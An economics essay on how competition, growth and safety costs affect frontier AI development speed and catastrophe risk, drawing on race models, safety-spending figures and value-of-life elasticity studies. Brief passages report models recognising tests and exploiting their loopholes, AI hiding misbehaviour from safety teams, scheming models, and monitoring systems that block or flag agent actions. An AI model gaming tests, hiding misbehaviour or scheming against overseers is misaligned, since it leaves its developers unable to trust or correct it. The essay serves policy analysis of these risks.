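*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much slower developers would go if they acted together. It covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. With a smaller share, it reaches the end of the period later but has more time for safety research. Gan values an extra month of delay by how much it would lower the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period.

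Under a common rule that sets one share for everybody, the developers should accept another month whenever it lowers the cumulative hazard by more than r, the monthly discount rate. A developer in a race needs a much larger reduction:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner of commercial leadership, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. A developer that waits alone removes danger only from its own work, which is one Nth of the total, but bears the full loss from its own delay, so its hurdle is N times the discount rate. Waiting alone also improves its rivals' chances of winning commercial leadership, which adds the second term. A common rule leaves everyone's chances unchanged because it burdens all developers equally.

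Gan assumes three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth half the industry's final value. With κ at 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

| | Hurdle for a month of delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
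|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the danger it creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for arriving first | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that racing developers would put half of their computing power into capability. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such speed, given the rest of the scenario, and how much a common rule would then achieve. It can't show that competition makes real developers move fast.

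The chance of catastrophe is 75% when developers race and 6% under a common rule. The gap arises because developers compete for the prize and because each ignores some of the danger it creates. The contest's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each developer first has to count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the danger behaves as though every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large. Gan reports an average share of 65% over the two orders, which falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

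If one developer alone cuts its capability research to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. That is still a large reduction, but the developer gives up nearly all its chance of winning the prize.

More spending on safety also reduces the danger less than it seems to, because developers respond by going faster. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% of computing power to 25%, capability research would rise from 50% to 75% and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the chance would be 4%. Gan concludes from this that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, would not slow a race. The result also implies that developers made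 wealthier by growth could pay for much more safety research and still leave most of the danger in place.

Growth could change the outcome of Gan's model through the prize, the length of the period and the discount rate. Only the prize's share of total value matters, so a boom that multiplies the prize and the developers' other business by the same factor has no effect. If the prize triples while the other business stays the same, the developers race as fast as they can, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. If the prize shrinks to a third, the chance falls to 49%. The effect of growth therefore depends on whether it mainly enlarges what developers already have or what only the winner will get.

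A shorter period also makes developers race harder, because it makes a month of delay worth less without changing their hurdle. Delay is worth less because the same danger is concentrated in fewer months, so each month of delay exposes everyone to more of it while safety research catches up. With κ unchanged, developers put 33% of their computing power into capability if the period would last 36 months at full speed, and the maximum of 95% if it would last nine months.

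The discount rate may matter most, since it raises the hurdle even under a common rule. Suppose that rapid growth pushed it from 0.25% a month to 5%, or 60% a year. By the Ramsey formula with impatience at 1%, this would take growth of about 59% a year if γ is 1, or about 30% if γ is 2. In Gan's model, the best common rule for the developers would then last 28 months instead of 69, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53% instead of 6%. This would happen even without rivalry. A cartel of developers that cared only about discounted profits would rush because delayed profits would be worth so much less, which is the delay-cost argument in a different setting. A government that valued lives would have no reason to discount them at the same rate.

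### When richer developers are safer

Development costs nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's models, and developers in Gan's already own their computing power. Real developers have to pay for both. If money is their main constraint, a richer developer could buy more safety without slowing down.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this by letting developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, while better safety raises the odds that it avoids a disaster harming everyone. More powerful systems can be harder to make safe, so performance may also reduce safety:

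performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Here A and B are constants, α and β measure how well each kind of research responds to more computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β.

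If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. Suppose cheaper chips let every developer use four times as much computing power on each kind of research, which doubles performance. With θ at 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 41%. With θ at 1.5, they fall by 29%, because the danger from the systems grows faster than safety research can reduce it.

The same condition determines whether larger profits help. Multiplying both the prize and the cost of a disaster by ten while the price of computing power stays the same has the same effect as cutting that price to a tenth. Profit levels therefore matter in this model, but whether higher profits make developers safer depends on a technical fact about AI. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety improves predictably with computing power on particular tests, but note that researchers have studied this much less than performance.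 Nobody has measured θ for the risks that worry people most.

The effect of uneven growth depends on how large an advantage it gives one developer. If one developer gets computing power cheaply enough, its rivals can hardly compete, and it can be very safe. But developers slightly behind may try to catch up by cutting safety, as Jensen explains in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the research. A boom that makes one developer somewhat richer than the rest could therefore be more dangerous than one that enriches them all equally, at least until the leader is far ahead.

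*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers who divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each developer more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of "doom" depends on whether the number of developers is above or below a critical level. According to an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few developers, because they then spend some of the money on it. When there are many, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

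A boom tends to give existing developers more money and attract new ones. In this model, the extra money can improve safety but the newcomers reduce it, so growth alone isn't enough to predict whether the industry will become safer.

Beyond the critical size, developers keep racing even though they expect advanced AI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the Harris School article that a disaster would hit companies whether or not they stayed in the market, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which developers deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss. In that model, a more severe shared catastrophe enlarges the region.

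This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that a higher hazard rate makes developers stop sooner. The models differ on what stopping achieves. In *Racing to Ruin*, a developer that stops at the right moment can expect its rival to see this and stop too, which ends the danger. In the suicide region, a developer that holds back faces the same catastrophe and also loses the prize, so greater danger gives it no reason to hold back. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether rivals would respond. According to the Harris School article, they should if a company can convincingly commit to moving slowly. In Gan's model, the two rivals respond only partially.

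### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make companies too slow to release AI systems. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each choose between releasing a system now and testing it first. If a system proves unsafe, its owner pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. The company that releases first keeps a larger share of the market later. But if the two systems are similar, a company that waits can learn from its rival's release whether its own is safe, without risking anything.

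When the systems are fairly likely to be safe, both companies may release too early because each wants to be first. As the danger rises, each would rather let the other try first, and fewer release early than would maximize their combined profits. When the danger is higher still, neither releases early, and neither would if they acted together. Premature release is more likely when the first mover has a strong advantage. It is also more likely when the systems are very similar, because both are then more likely to be safe at once and being first is worth more.

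In this model, larger profits encourage companies to release early unless liability grows with them. In the simplest case, with one company, one period and no testing, the company releases its system if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1/(1 + L), where L is its liability divided by its profit from a safe system. With liability at four times profit, the limit is 20%. If profit doubles and liability doesn't, the limit rises to 33%. If both double, it stays at 20%. Penalties fixed in dollars therefore deter a growing industry less each year, while penalties set as a share of revenue would grow with the industry.

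A fast-growing market also makes the later period more valuable. That favours going first, since the benefits of a lead come later, but it also raises the value of learning from a rival before committing. Waiting to learn helps only when the mistake is one a company can survive and reverse. It gives no protection against the catastrophes in the other models, because nobody can learn from a release that kills everyone.

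### Whose losses count

The rule for when a developer stops closely resembles Jones's rule for how long a society should run a dangerous AI. In Jones's rule, society continues as long as growth exceeds the hazard rate multiplied by v(c), the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. A developer continues as long as profit growth exceeds the hazard rate itself, because it counts only the profit it would lose. The table gives the highest yearly hazard rate that society and a developer would each accept in return for 10% growth.

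| | Income or profit as today | Twice as high | Ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, γ = 1 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Household, γ = 2 | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.14% |
| Developer that maximises profit | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The argument that growth makes people safer relies on a wealth effect that the race models lack. Households become more careful as they get richer because extra consumption matters less and less to them, while their lives stay just as valuable. A profit-maximising developer values its billionth dollar as much as its first, so getting richer doesn't make it more careful. This result doesn't depend on rivalry, since a profit-maximising monopoly would have the same bottom row.

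Valuing lives would not make a developer more cautious as it got richer if the marginal utility of money did not fall. Suppose a developer's owner feared death as much as the average American does today but had a γ of 0, so that every dollar was worth the same. The highest hazard rate the owner would accept would start at 1.7%, then rise to 2.9% at twice the wealth and 6.7% at ten times the wealth. The owner would accept more risk as they got richer because each dollar would keep its full value and there would be more dollars to gain.

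However, a company's owners would also die in an extinction. If an owner's consumption rose and fell with the company's profit, and the owner had the preferences in the table's middle row, the company should follow the household's rule instead. In the earlier example with a hazard rate of 20% and profit growth of 80%, the developers would then stop at once instead of after three and a half years. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that developers count none of the losses to society, and Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that restraint is easier to sustain if they count any.

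That assumption is too bleak about people, but AI's owners seem to accept more risk than the household's rule allows. Under that rule, with γ at 2, someone who consumes a thousand times as much as the average American should accept a hazard rate of no more than about 0.0014% a year for 10% growth. Very rich people fund and run the leading developers, and many of them have put the danger far higher than that. They may continue because they expect AI to lengthen their lives, which in Jones's model justifies much larger risks. They may care about things besides consumption, such as being first. Or they may believe that if they stopped, somebody else would build the same thing.

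Wealth raises what a person would pay for a given reduction in risk. Developers who believe that stopping alone would hardly reduce the risk might therefore become willing to pay enormous sums for safety as they get richer, yet not slow down. They should also become keener on a rule that applies to every developer, since that would reduce the risk.

Countries face the same problem on a larger scale. The introduction to Shulman's 80,000 Hours interview describes a world in which any country that delays an AI-driven boom could lose its power to rivals whose economies have grown ten, then a hundred, then a thousand times as large. Rich countries already show a kind of caution by restricting new homes, factories and power plants, and these limits have raised housing prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. Shulman doesn't expect such limits to prevent an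 enormous building boom once AI and robots make one possible. Places such as China and Dubai already build cities very quickly, and he argues that people allow more construction where "the payouts are much higher".

On this view, growth weakens caution by making it more expensive, even in societies rich enough to afford it. But the housing example only partly supports this view. Building in San Francisco has been very lucrative for decades, yet the restrictions remain because the people who benefit from them control the permits and lose little when construction goes elsewhere. A country that restricted AI would lose much more if the work moved abroad, so its restrictions would be harder to maintain unless its rivals had accepted them too.

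## Whether safety costs stay a fixed share as growth speeds up

In the models where growth makes a society safer, people buy safety by giving up a share of their consumption or output. A richer society may be more willing to give up a tenth of it, but that helps only if safety still costs about a tenth. Some safety measures take time instead of money, and AI is changing how much human work the others need.

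### Cost, performance and date

A careful developer can lose to a careless one because its AI costs more, performs worse or arrives later. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, argues that how much each disadvantage matters depends on how AI develops. Suppose one project's AI could improve so suddenly that it gave its owners control of the future. A rival system twice as capable and half the price would still lose if it took 100 days longer to build. If AI instead transformed the economy over several decades, with nobody in overall control, a system that arrived late could still win customers, and price and quality would decide which systems spread.

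Faster growth therefore tends to make being late the most serious handicap. But slow growth is also risky for careful developers, because it gives many designs time to appear and gives the small savings from dropping a precaution time to determine the winner. Kokotajlo suggests hoping for a growth rate in between.

| Safety measure | Main handicap for the developer | What happens as growth speeds up |
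|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Cost, or lateness if it displaces capability research | Can stay a fixed share |
| Monitoring AI agents | Cost | Computing cost grows with use, and human checking becomes relatively dearer |
| Refusing some uses | Performance | The loss grows with the market the developer turns down |
| Outside testing | Cost, and lateness if release waits for it | Fees shrink as a share, but waiting costs more |
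| Waiting periods | Lateness | A fixed wait costs more |

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) compares two sources of computing power for safety research. A developer can take it from customers, which worsens their service without delaying new capabilities, or from capability research, which delays later capabilities. In the paper's baseline, taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. For the same loss to customers, the best tested rule that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. So in this model a developer can remove about a third of the risk without any delay, though the remaining risk is still enormous.

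### What the measures cost now

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways for the public to track AI development. It cautioned that the figure doesn't measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model, IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

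The 6% can be roughly converted into money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025. If Anthropic does the same, safety research gets about 3% of its computing power, or $300 million a quarter, which is less than 2% of its revenue. If spending keeps quadrupling each year and the share stays the same, Anthropic will spend $1.2 billion a quarter on safety computing a year later, even if it is no more willing to pay for safety.

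Gan's models of the race start with 5% of all computing power going to safety, so even Anthropic may be devoting less to safety than that. Other developers may devote less still. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded Anthropic highest of nine companies and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

The share of staff who work on safety is harder to establish. *How much of AI labs research is safety* uses an AI model to classify each company's published research by title, but its results are hard to compare across companies because the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from website posts and those for Google DeepMind come from an index of papers. The results would also overstate the share of safety research at a company that published its safety work and kept the rest secret.

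Monitoring seems to interrupt AI agents very little. Anthropic has a system that checks its agents' actions before they happen, and it blocked about one in 47,000 actions in August 2026, IT之家 reports. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. These figures don't measure how much computing power the systems use. If agents did four times as much work a year later, people would have to read about 200 transcripts a week to keep the same coverage.

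When an AI company refuses to allow a use of its model, it loses whatever the customer would have paid. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Developers publish less about how long they test a model before releasing it, although that figure matters most when growth is fast. Testing is also getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers therefore need more effort to reach the same confidence, even before they test for any new danger.

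Some proposed rules would impose a delay on purpose. Gan describes an AI Futures Project proposal that would let a company use AI in its own research only after a lag, nine months in the group's example. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. A model nine months behind the latest could handle tasks about two fifths as long at the old rate, but only about a fifth as long at the new one, so the same rule has become about twice as restrictive.

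Faster growth in computing power makes the nine-month lag more costly, but it shortens the setback from a cap on the share of computing power used for capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a cap cuts that share from 66% to 20%. This sets a company's capability research budget back by about ten months if its total computing power quadruples every year, and by about 21 months if the total only doubles.

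### The dispute over one per cent

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of complying with proposed American safety rules. The rules would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Alexander puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, which already run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and assumes a large company would spend $25 million on the same work. Training a next-generation model might cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about a thousandth to the cost.

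People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for later requirements, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips. At a total of 2%, safety rules would cut a tenfold American lead over China in computing power to about 9.8-fold.

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan objected that a company can't separate safety work from everything else it does. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but Krishnan believes it slows the business by far more than that. He expects safety rules to do similar damage by making companies hesitant and putting off talented recruits. Alexander replied there that his 1% figure already included this kind of friction.

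Neither Alexander nor Krishnan measured the friction. Alexander relied on what a few insiders told him, and Krishnan on an analogy. When computing power quadruples every year, it grows by 1% in about two and a half days, so Alexander's 1% leaves room for little delay. If the rules held up a release by a week, the effect would be like losing about 2.6% of computing power. A 90-day wait would be like reducing the tenfold lead to about sevenfold. Alexander's figure is therefore believable only if the testing and paperwork happen alongside other work.

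### Work that does not get faster

Safety could become more expensive relative to the rest of AI development if AI speeds up development while people still have to judge whether the result is safe. The economist William Baumol described this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, while factories make far more per hour. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with other people's, or they would find other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods.

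Suppose developing a model takes 90 units of work and making it safe takes 10, and AI then halves the development work every year. The table shows safety's share of the total under four assumptions.

| | Now | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work never speeds up | 10% | 47% | 78% |
| Half of it speeds up as fast as development | 10% | 33% | 65% |
| All of it speeds up as fast as development | 10% | 10% | 10% |
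| It speeds up more, with the work falling to a quarter each year | 10% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

Automating half of the safety work helps surprisingly little, because the other half soon accounts for nearly all of the cost.

In the top row, total work falls from 100 units to about 21 in three years, so society could do the same safety work much more easily than before, even though its share of the total has almost quintupled. Baumol's disease is therefore a small problem for a single planner, but it is a large one when developers are racing, because a developer that skips the safety work now saves 47% of its costs instead of 10%.

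Cost disease can affect capability research too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research in which some tasks still need people. If those tasks shrink too slowly, they take up a growing part of the cost of research and eventually determine its pace. AI development would then slow, and safety's share would stop rising. The price of safety rises most when people remain essential for safety but not for making AI more capable.

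In Gan's model of risk ceilings, growth in computing power alone doubles the speed of capability research every year but doesn't speed up safety research, whose speed depends on its share of computing power rather than the amount. To keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1%, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times safer, which means halving the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so the work takes at least 17 months however much computing power grows.

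If AI made safety research twice as productive, the 17 months would fall to less than nine, so whether AI can speed up that research matters at least as much as how much developers spend on it. Gan bases these numbers on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

### Why the price may peak in the middle

Unlike better solar panels, better AI might help people do safety research and negotiate treaties. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that AI therefore changes both how much safety work is necessary and how much society can manage. If AI automates capability research before safety research, developers have to put a larger share of their resources into safety to keep up, but if the order is reversed, they can put in a smaller share. AI that helps companies and countries agree on limits would also let them bear a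 higher safety cost than they could alone.

Cotton-Barratt expects the necessary share to start low, peak when AI is somewhat more intelligent than people, and eventually fall. At first, an AI about as clever as a person would find it hard to build its own power base or secretly run a leading research laboratory, and the company that owned it would be watching for trouble. Later, researchers would have worked out a general theory of AI safety and found designs that need little supervision.

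Research automation is also likely to be most uneven during that middle period. Before it, every field moves at the speed of human researchers, so none can get far ahead. After it, AI can do all kinds of research well. In between, AI might transform capability research while safety research still depends on people, partly because capability progress is easier to measure. Safety research could get ahead instead, but a serious chance that capability does is enough to make the period dangerous.

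In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, risk falls because a richer society chooses to pay more for safety. In Cotton-Barratt's account, safety also gets cheaper, but only after a period when it is unusually expensive. If the price peaked within a year or two of a sudden acceleration in growth, society would face that peak before it had gained most of the wealth.

Cotton-Barratt presents this as a rough picture, without much confidence. The later fall in price seems to me its weakest part, because no measurement supports it and it depends partly on AI becoming good at questions with no clear way to check the answer.

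### Which research AI is taking over

Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to company figures reported by IT之家. It did none of the work fully autonomously, and another copy of Claude made these assessments. METR, which examined Anthropic from August to October, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, Globaia reports.

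AI has also made some safety research much cheaper. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

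AI models have made a similar jump in capability research, on a task with a clear score. When Anthropic asked its models to make a small training program run faster, the average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speedup.

Both successes came on problems where a computer could score the answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) studied more open-ended problems and found preliminary evidence that agents can't yet do this research on their own. Its two case studies come from the middle of a year of rapid progress, so they may already understate what AI can do.

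Safety research probably includes more of the work that is hard to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a programme in which each generation of AI helps to make the next one safe. The programme would ultimately produce a reliable estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming (secretly working toward its own goals). Nobody can check that estimate against a known answer before the model is released. The programme also helps only if the first model isn't scheming.

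Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that safety may also lag because AI systems could hide their misbehaviour, making safety look better than it is. They note that nobody knows whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do, and recommend that companies survey their staff to find out.

The 2026 evidence suggests that AI is quickly lowering the cost of the parts of capability and safety research that a computer can score. It doesn't show that AI is automating capability research faster than safety research as a whole. If a larger share of safety work can't be scored by a computer, the price of safety will rise relative to that of development, though less steeply than in the top row of the table. Anthropic expects people's ability to review code to become a bottleneck for AI development too, since Claude can write code faster than they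 can read it. A developer can remove that bottleneck by reviewing less, which would add to what it saves by being careless.

### A 90-day wait

If the economy grows at 2% a year, a 90-day wait leaves output about 0.5% lower than it would otherwise have been. If output doubles every year, the same wait leaves it about 16% lower. To keep the loss at 0.5%, the wait would have to last less than three days, which is too short for people to do much useful testing.

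The 16% gap would close if growth levelled off. For example, if output doubled every year for five years and then stopped growing, the wait would cost about 3.7% of total output over the first ten years.

Delaying a new model's release also doesn't stop the rest of the economy. People would keep using existing models and finding new uses for them. If new models accounted for half of the growth, the loss would be about 8% instead of 16%.

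Repeated waits are more costly, particularly if growth speeds up because developers release models more often. A 90-day wait after every 12 months of development slows progress by about a fifth. The same wait slows progress by a third if AI shortens development to six months, and by half if AI shortens it to three. Developers could avoid much of this delay by starting on the next model while they test the last one. Doing so would save less time if a rule also barred them from using the untested model in their research.

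Some safety work earns back part of its cost. Krishnan argues that much safety work is ordinary engineering, because customers want a model that follows instructions, doesn't invent facts and doesn't flatter them. If Anthropic would have used half of its 6% the same way just to sell a better product, it would be giving up only 3% of its research computing power for safety.

This overlap also makes it hard to write a rule that limits capability research but not safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research as something else. Their choice makes evasion harder but would also count some safety work against the limit.

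Safety measures can also prevent delays. Alexander points out that governments tend to overreact after a disaster, so modest rules now might avoid much harsher ones later. Suppose a precaution takes 1% of output and halves the chance of an accident that would lead the government to stop AI development for 90 days. If output doubles every year, the precaution pays for itself when the chance of such an accident is above about one in eight. At 2% growth, the stoppage would cost only 0.5% of output, so the precaution would never pay for itself in this way. Faster growth makes delays more expensive, which also makes precautions that prevent them more valuable.

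## Whether richer societies have paid more for safety

In the planner models, growth leads to safety because people give up a larger share of their income for it as they get richer. Economists test this with the income elasticity of willingness to pay, the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when income rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, people offer the same share of their income for a given reduction in risk however rich they are. Above 1, the share rises with income. Between 0 and 1, it falls, though the dollar amount still grows. At 0.5, for example, someone whose income rises tenfold will pay about three times as much as before, so the share falls to about a third of what it was. A safety measure that costs a fixed share of income therefore becomes easier to accept as people get richer only if the elasticity is above 1.

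### What the value of life implies about γ

In money, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c), the wellbeing it brings divided by marginal utility. When consumption rises by 1%, u(c) rises by 1/v(c) per cent and u′(c) falls by γ per cent, so

income elasticity = γ + 1/v(c)

For the average American, v(c) is about 6, so the elasticity should be about 0.17 higher than γ. It would have to be about 2.2 if γ is 2, the value Hall and Jones prefer, and about 1.7 if γ is 1.5, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example.

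Most estimates come from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, pooled 953 such estimates from 68 studies. They found an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and about 1.1 across 13 other countries. The elasticity was highest where the value of life was low, which suggests that income matters less as countries get richer. However, a more direct test found no significant effect. Surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety show a similar pattern. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

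Comparisons between countries are seriously flawed. In the wage studies, the average estimated value of a life was $15.6 million outside the United States and $13.0 million inside it, even though incomes outside were about 30% lower. Viscusi and Masterman think that researchers elsewhere treat American figures as a benchmark and tend not to publish results that look too low.

The largest collection of evidence comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its *Potential VSL adjustment factors* draws on 276 studies from 49 countries and reports elasticities of 0.5 to 1.5, mostly 1 or slightly more. A companion chapter, *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, advises governments to assume 1 and to check their results with 0.5 in rich countries and 1.5 in poorer ones. It values a life at $8.5 million in the United States and $8.4 million in the European Union, although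 Americans are considerably richer.

### Following one society through time

Growth makes a whole society richer over time, so the most relevant studies follow one population for years. The very few that exist give higher elasticities. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) reports that Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn found an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7 for American workers between 1940 and 1980. When the OECD looked only at changes within countries, it got 1.6, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 4.8.

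Taiwan provides the best evidence from a period of fast growth. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) used wages from 1982 to 1997 to estimate the value of a life. Over that period, output per head rose about 2.5-fold, the death rate at work fell by half, and the value of a life rose fivefold. That implies an elasticity of about 1.8 with respect to output per head, but about 3.4 with respect to household earnings, which rose only 60%.

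However, workers choose their jobs, which affects the value economists infer from their pay. After correcting for this, Hammitt and colleagues found an elasticity of only 0.65 to 0.91. The correction relies on how the value of life varies with each worker's household income, so it may leave out changes in attitudes that affected everyone as the country developed.

*Valuing Mortality Risk in China* (Hammitt, Geng and colleagues, 2019) compared surveys taken in the Chinese city of Chengdu in 2005 and 2016. It found that the value of a life rose 25-fold while median income rose less than fourfold, an elasticity of about 2.5. Yet within each survey, richer people were willing to pay only slightly more than poorer people. Part of the rise may reflect the surveys' opening prices, which were at most 100 yuan in 2005 and at least 300 in 2016. People often take an opening price as a hint about what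 is reasonable.

The table compares the main estimates. The implied γ assumes that v(c) is 6 everywhere. The last column shows how a tenfold rise in income changes the share of income people would pay for the same reduction in risk.

| Evidence | Income elasticity | Implied γ | Share paid after a tenfold rise, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent surveys in rich countries | 0.1–0.4 | Below 0.25 | 0.1–0.3 |
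| Wages within the United States | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Wages in Taiwan, corrected for job choice | 0.65–0.91 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.4–0.8 |
| OECD's recommended value | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Wages in other countries | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| American wages from 1940 to 1980 | 1.5–1.7 | 1.3–1.5 | 3.2–5.0 |

These numbers differ for several reasons. Survey respondents often misjudge tiny risks and misreport their incomes, which hides part of the effect of income. Studies over time overstate that effect because they include the effects of everything else that changed, such as better medicine or less tolerance of danger.

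Only the bottom row supports the planner models as their authors use them. An elasticity of 1 implies a γ of about 0.8, which makes eventual catastrophe certain in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. The central cases in Jones and in Hall and Jones use a γ of 2, which looks too high for every row.

Other evidence points to a higher γ. Kaplow, in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, notes that people's financial choices imply a γ above 1, often well above 1, which should make the elasticity just as high. He considers the low estimates from labour and product markets an anomaly. According to Hammitt and colleagues, later work showed that the elasticity can be lower than γ if people can vary their working hours, so γ can't be safely inferred from the elasticity. But the elasticity is the more direct evidence for predicting how much people will pay for safety, because it measures how that payment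 changes with income, while γ only helps to explain the change.

Very low elasticities also can't hold over large differences in income. Hammitt and Robinson consider someone in sub-Saharan Africa earning $1,900 a year, when the average American earned $46,000. At an elasticity of 0.5, that person would pay 7% of a year's income to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, five times the share an American would pay. This is hard to believe of someone who struggles to buy food. So the elasticity between very poor and rich people is probably at least 1. An AI boom could make American incomes 24 times higher too, but no society has ever been that rich.

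### Health spending

Records of health spending go back further, but spending differs slightly from willingness to pay. A richer person may spend more because they buy more protection or because its price has risen, without being willing to pay more for the same protection.

American income per head roughly tripled between 1950 and 2000, and so did health's share of spending. For income alone to explain that, health spending would have had to rise by about 2% for each 1% rise in income. Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo tested this in a 2013 paper using changes in the oil price, which made some areas of the southern United States richer than others for reasons unrelated to health. Hospital spending rose by only about 0.7% for each 1% of extra income, with a confidence interval reaching no higher than 1.1%. At the 0.7% rate, income growth alone would have reduced health's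 share of spending by more than a quarter between 1950 and 2000.

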